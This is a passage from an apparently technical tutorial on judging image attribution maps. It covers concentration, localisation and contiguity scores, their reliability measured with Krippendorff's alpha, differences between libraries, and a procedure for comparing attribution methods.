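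If a model is trained with a penalty on diffuse attributions, its maps may still be entirely faithful. Training may have made the model depend on fewer inputs, in which case its maps should be concentrated. But a high Gini coefficient is then the target of the training, so it is not independent evidence. The model can also satisfy the penalty by continuing to use many inputs while its gradients change so that their attributions look small. Removing the low-scored inputs would help distinguish these cases, because the prediction should hardly change if the model really ignores them.

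A reference image can also raise the Gini coefficient by forcing the scores of important pixels to zero. Erion and colleagues note that Integrated Gradients with a black reference can't show a black pixel as important. In a white-on-black picture of a handwritten digit, the gap at the top distinguishes an open 4 from a 9. The gap is black, so its pixels score zero however much the classifier depends on them.

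A map can score better on the Gini coefficient by leaving out evidence. If the evidence is spread evenly over 20% of the pixels, a faithful map has a coefficient of 0.80. If half of those pixels are black, a map made with a black reference leaves them out and covers only 10% of the pixels, so its coefficient is 0.90.

Erion and colleagues' expected gradients method averages over many training examples instead of using a single reference. It beat Integrated Gradients in 17 of 18 tests of how well an attribution method finds the important inputs, mostly by small margins. These tests used synthetic data, so they don't show how much the change would help on photographs.

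Smoothing is harder to judge. It can raise a map's energy share while the model and the attribution method stay the same. Suppose a map has the values 3 and −1 in the two cells inside a box and 2 and −2 in the two cells outside. The energy share counts only positive values, so it is 3/5, or 0.60. Averaging each pair gives 1 and 1 inside and 0 and 0 outside, which raises the energy share to 1.

Rao and colleagues tried this on a larger scale by blurring the maps of Integrated Gradients. On the VGG11 network, with images 448 pixels wide and a blur 257 pixels wide, the blurred maps localised better than Grad-CAM on the grid test. They did slightly worse on DiFull, because the blur spread importance into neighbouring quarters.

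Blurring cancels positive and negative noise, so the blurred map may be a better estimate of each region's net evidence, but the improvement could also be cosmetic. The higher localisation score isn't enough to tell which interpretation is right. Blurring the maps of a simpler method, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, helped on VGG11 but not on networks with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales internal values.

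### What the scores can reasonably claim

Many of these objections target a claim that the more careful papers don't make. Trędowicz and colleagues present concentration and contiguity as descriptions of how a map distributes importance. Kuturin and colleagues recommend their region ensemble for locating edits, and explicitly not as an explanation. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* reports both localisation and faithfulness because neither is sufficient alone.

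The scores are much easier to defend as measures of readability and plausibility than as measures of faithfulness. A contiguity of 0.90 instead of 0.51 means that far fewer of the selected patches are isolated. That may well help a person who has to act on the map, since even a perfectly faithful map is of little use to someone who can't understand it.

Faithfulness tests aren't fully reliable either. Removing part of an image creates a picture unlike those the model trained on, so the model's output may partly reflect the damage rather than the missing evidence. When Kuturin and colleagues replaced blurring with a uniform average colour on an earlier version of their detector, the deletion advantage of their superpixel methods changed sign. Overlap with a bounding box doesn't depend on how pixels are removed, so it is a useful second check when there is good reason to think the object is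 the evidence.

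## How to compare attribution methods with these scores

Researchers mostly use these scores to rank attribution methods. A ranking is worth reporting only if another sample of similar images would probably produce the same one.

### Reliability

Psychologists face a similar problem with questionnaires, because they can't check a score against a direct observation of a trait such as anxiety. They can check whether a test gives consistent results, which they call reliability. A test has to be reliable to measure anything well, but it may be reliable and still measure the wrong thing.

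Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied this idea to saliency maps. They asked, among other things, whether different images rank the methods alike and whether metrics meant to measure the same property agree. To answer the question about images, they treated each image as a judge who ranks the methods, and measured the judges' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

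α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement between images and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable.

With two methods and many images, alpha depends only on the share p of images on which method A beats method B. The methods' ranking differs between two randomly chosen images with probability 2p(1 − p), compared with 1/2 by chance, so α = (2p − 1)². Winning on 80% of the images gives an alpha of only 0.36, and reaching 0.65 requires winning on about 90%.

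A low alpha means that the ranking on the next image is hard to predict, but the average difference can still be real. If A wins on 60% of 10,000 images, alpha is only 0.04, yet chance alone would almost never produce so many wins. Someone choosing a method for a large dataset can rely on the average, but a doctor who has to trust one map needs a high alpha.

### Tests of reliability

Tomsett and colleagues tested only faithfulness metrics. They used one network, all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, four attribution methods and an edge detector that ignores the model. Two of the metrics delete pixels, starting with either the most or the least important, and measure how far the class probability falls.

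The highest alpha was 0.48, from deleting 100 pixels, most important first, and filling them with the dataset's average colour. Excluding the edge detector, whose rank was more consistent across images than those of the real methods, lowered alpha to 0.37. Excluding it and also filling the pixels with random colours instead of the average lowered alpha to 0.13.

The metrics also disagreed with each other. When deleted pixels were filled with the average colour, the method that multiplies each pixel by its gradient ranked first if deletion started with the most important pixels and last if it started with the least important. The edge detector ranked first in the second case. Tomsett and colleagues stress that results from one model show only that such metrics can be unreliable. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes changing how the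 classifier is trained to make rankings more consistent, but this doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

Stassin, Englebert and colleagues included the Gini coefficient among 14 metrics in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*. They scored nine attribution methods and three dummy maps (random noise, an edge map and a centred blob) on 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The Gini coefficient and entropy ranked the maps almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.97 and 1.0 for two networks on ImageNet and 0.94 on CIFAR-10. Twelve maps form 66 pairs, so a correlation of 0.94 means that the two measures ordered only two pairs differently. Reporting entropy alongside the Gini coefficient therefore adds little.

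Metrics of different kinds, such as concentration and faithfulness, showed no significant correlation across both ImageNet networks, but with only twelve maps, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. None of the faithfulness metrics consistently ranked the three dummies at the bottom, and two of these metrics gave random noise a good rank on ResNet-50.

*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) uses 256 correctly classified images from each of eight datasets. Most of its metrics test faithfulness, but one, Impact Coverage, is close to top-k overlap. To compute it, the researchers paste an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to change the model's answer, into each image and set k to the number of pixels in the patch. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the top-k pixels and the patch.

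Impact Coverage had the highest alpha of all the metrics Gevaert and colleagues tested. The patch is also a better-grounded target than a bounding box, because it is known to have changed the model's answer. But methods with coarse maps scored best, and Gevaert and colleagues suspect that Impact Coverage is biased towards them because it treats all parts of the patch as equally important. Such a bias would itself raise alpha, since it would give the same methods higher scores on every image.

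Gevaert and colleagues found that versions of a metric with different fill values generally correlated well and were largely redundant. Stassin and colleagues found that the fill value changed the order of the methods for most faithfulness metrics. These results are compatible because Gevaert and colleagues computed correlations across images within each method, while Stassin and colleagues computed them across methods, using each method's average score. If a new fill value adds 0.1 to one method's score on every image, that method's old and new scores correlate perfectly, but its rank among the methods can change. The comparison by Stassin and colleagues is therefore more relevant for ranking methods.

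In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) tested the reliability of the energy share as well. They arranged four photographs in a 2×2 mosaic, two of them from the target class, and measured the share of positive importance on those two. The table gives the alpha for eight attribution methods.

| Photographs in the mosaics | ResNet-50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
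| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |

A score's reliability depends on the network and the photographs. The dog mosaics probably have the lowest alphas because the two breeds share many features.

Fresz and colleagues also report a score that is reliable but doesn't measure localisation. Their "sensitivity" is the share of importance on the target photographs that is positive. For four methods that can assign negative importance, it had an alpha of 0.98 on the dog mosaics with ResNet-50, where energy share had an alpha of 0.24. This is probably because some methods produce hardly any negative values, so they score near 1 wherever they place importance.

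The Gini coefficient and contiguity could have high alphas for a similar reason. For example, an enlarged Grad-CAM map is smooth on every image, so it would consistently rank above a speckled gradient map on contiguity. None of these four studies calculated alpha for the Gini coefficient or tested contiguity.

### Differences between software libraries

Quantus bases its Gini function on the code of Chalasani and colleagues. The *Sparseness* function in Xplique, another evaluation library, uses an algebraically equivalent formula. Both functions take absolute values by default. Quantus divides by the maximum and Xplique by the total, but this does not affect the score because the Gini coefficient does not depend on scale.

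The treatment of colour channels can change the score. The example in the Quantus documentation takes absolute gradients and sums them over the channels before scoring. The sum has no effect on the example's greyscale MNIST digits, which have one channel, but it would matter for colour photographs, which have three. Xplique averages the channels, but its documentation doesn't specify whether it takes absolute values before or after averaging. Suppose one pixel has the channel scores 3, −3 and 0, and another has 1, 1 and 1. Taking absolute values first and then summing gives totals of 6 and 3 and a Gini coefficient of 0.17. Averaging first gives 0 and 1 and a coefficient of 0.50. Scoring all six absolute values separately gives 0.39.

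Functions in the same library can also treat signs differently. Quantus takes absolute values for the Gini coefficient but not for Focus, its version of the energy share on mosaics, so strong evidence against the class counts only towards the Gini coefficient.

Researchers who use a library's top-k function should set k themselves and report it as a fraction of the map. A fixed k of 1,000 pixels is 2% of a 224×224 map but 98% of a 32×32 one. They may need to write their own code for contiguity. The three complexity metrics listed in Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics.ipynb* are the Gini coefficient, entropy and a count of scores above a threshold, and none uses the positions of the cells.

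### Comparing two methods image by image

The average difference between two methods' scores needs a confidence interval to show how much it might change with another sample of images. Suppose methods A and B have average overlaps of 0.52 and 0.49 on 200 images, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.20. If a researcher treats the two sets of scores as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.01 to 0.07, so the methods could have the same average overlap.

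But both methods' scores come from the same images, and a large box tends to raise both. It is better to subtract B's score from A's on each image and calculate the interval for the average of those 200 differences. If the methods' scores correlate at 0.8 across images, the interval runs from 0.01 to 0.05, so A's lead is unlikely to result from the choice of images.

Pairing helps less when the correlation between methods' scores is low. On the cat and car mosaics, Fresz and colleagues found that most correlations between methods were close to 0, with a maximum of 0.54. The target covers half of every mosaic, so differences in target size can't make the scores rise together.

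Another useful figure is the share of images on which A beats B, which Gevaert and colleagues call the probability of superiority. If A has the higher average but wins on only 45% of the images, its lead must come from large wins on a minority of images. Gevaert and colleagues used this measure to compare DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, a slower method based on it. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP won on 60% to 80% of the images for most metrics, but on handwritten digits, DeepLIFT won on more than half of the images for almost all metrics.

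Comparing many methods calls for wider intervals. Nine methods form 36 pairs, so even if no two methods differed, 95% intervals would produce about two false differences on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, which here gives 99.86% intervals.

These intervals account for the choice of images but not the choice of network, so a ranking from one network may not hold on another. Using ImageNet mosaics, Fresz and colleagues found that LIME had the highest average energy share of eight methods on ResNet-50 but only the fifth highest on VGG11.

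### A procedure for the comparison

1. Fix the model, the images and the target class before computing any maps. Rankings can change with the model and the dataset, so scores from different studies aren't directly comparable. In a photograph of a dog and a ball, maps for the two classes should differ, so every method has to explain the class whose box is in use.

2. Apply the same preprocessing to all maps, and report how it treats signs, colour channels and scaling. These choices can change the Gini coefficient by more than the methods differ. If one method discards negative values, discard them for all.

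3. Average every map down to the coarsest native grid in the comparison, so that all methods have the same number of cells and the same chance levels. Then compare the finer maps again on a finer grid. If their order changes, it depends on details that the coarse grid removes, and readers need to see both results.

4. Compute overlap and contiguity at several top-k fractions, because the winner can change with k. For contiguity, fractions well below one quarter are the most informative, because random selections score high at larger ones.

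5. Put random noise and a centred blob through the same steps. If the blob matches a method's overlap, the subject's usual position in the photograph is enough to explain the score. Leave the controls out when calculating alpha, because an obviously poor map can make the ranking of the real methods look more consistent than it is.

6. Correct the average overlap for box size, and report small and large boxes separately. Large boxes raise every method's score and can hide a difference on small objects.

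7. Compare methods image by image, with paired intervals and the share of images each method wins. If a method uses random sampling, as RISE does, run it again with a different random seed to see how much its scores change on the same images.

8. Report a faithfulness test beside the three scores, since none of them measures faithfulness. Use at least two ways of removing pixels, because the fill colour can change the ranking. On large images, removing whole regions may also give steadier results. Gevaert and colleagues repeated two versions of one test 100 times on each image, and the version that removed image segments had much less noise than the one that removed single pixels.

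A pilot study can reduce the work by ruling out some metrics early. Gevaert and colleagues ran one on 64 ImageNet images and dropped every metric with an alpha below 0.3. With two methods, an alpha of 0.3 means that one method wins on about 77% of the images. This is a reasonable way to find metrics that need few images to separate the methods, but it can also drop a valid metric on which the methods are about equally good.

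The result may not be a complete ranking. If A beats C at every k and on both grids, but beats B only in some of these settings, the paper can report that A is better than C and that the order of A and B depends on the settings.

### Why a combined score hides trade-offs

If you average the three scores into one number, which attribution method ranks first can depend entirely on the weights. The scores in this table are invented.

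| Method | Gini coefficient | Overlap | Contiguity | Equal weights | Half on Gini | Half on overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.67 | **0.73** | 0.60 |
| Q | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | **0.70** |
| R | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.95 | **0.70** | 0.68 | 0.66 |

In the last two columns, one score has half the weight and the other two have a quarter each. Each method ranks first in one of these columns. A reader who sees only that R scores 0.70 and Q scores 0.65 can't tell that Q is far better at finding the object.

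Equal weights aren't neutral either, because a difference of 0.1 in the Gini coefficient doesn't correspond to any fixed difference in overlap. Rescaling each score so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1 doesn't solve this. With equal weights, R still beats P after rescaling, by 0.56 to 0.39. But suppose the researcher adds a fourth method with a Gini coefficient of 0.50, an overlap of 0.45 and a contiguity of 0.05. It comes last, but its very low contiguity shrinks the rescaled differences in contiguity between the other three. P's combined score rises to 0.57 while R's stays at 0.56, so P wins, although neither method's maps have changed.

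A combined score can even rank a map that doesn't depend on the model above maps from attribution methods. In the READ experiment on Something-Something v2, the centre control had a contiguity of 1.00 and an IoU of 0.32. The average of the two is 0.66, which is higher than READ's 0.62 and MambaLRP's 0.61.

Without weighting the scores, a researcher can drop any method that is worse than another on every relevant score. To choose among the remaining methods, it is better to name the most important score in advance and set minimums for the others. For a tool that helps people locate objects, for example, the rule could be to choose the method with the highest overlap among those with a contiguity of at least 0.60. In the table, this rule selects Q. A reader who considers 0.60 too low can see that a minimum of 0.70 would select R.
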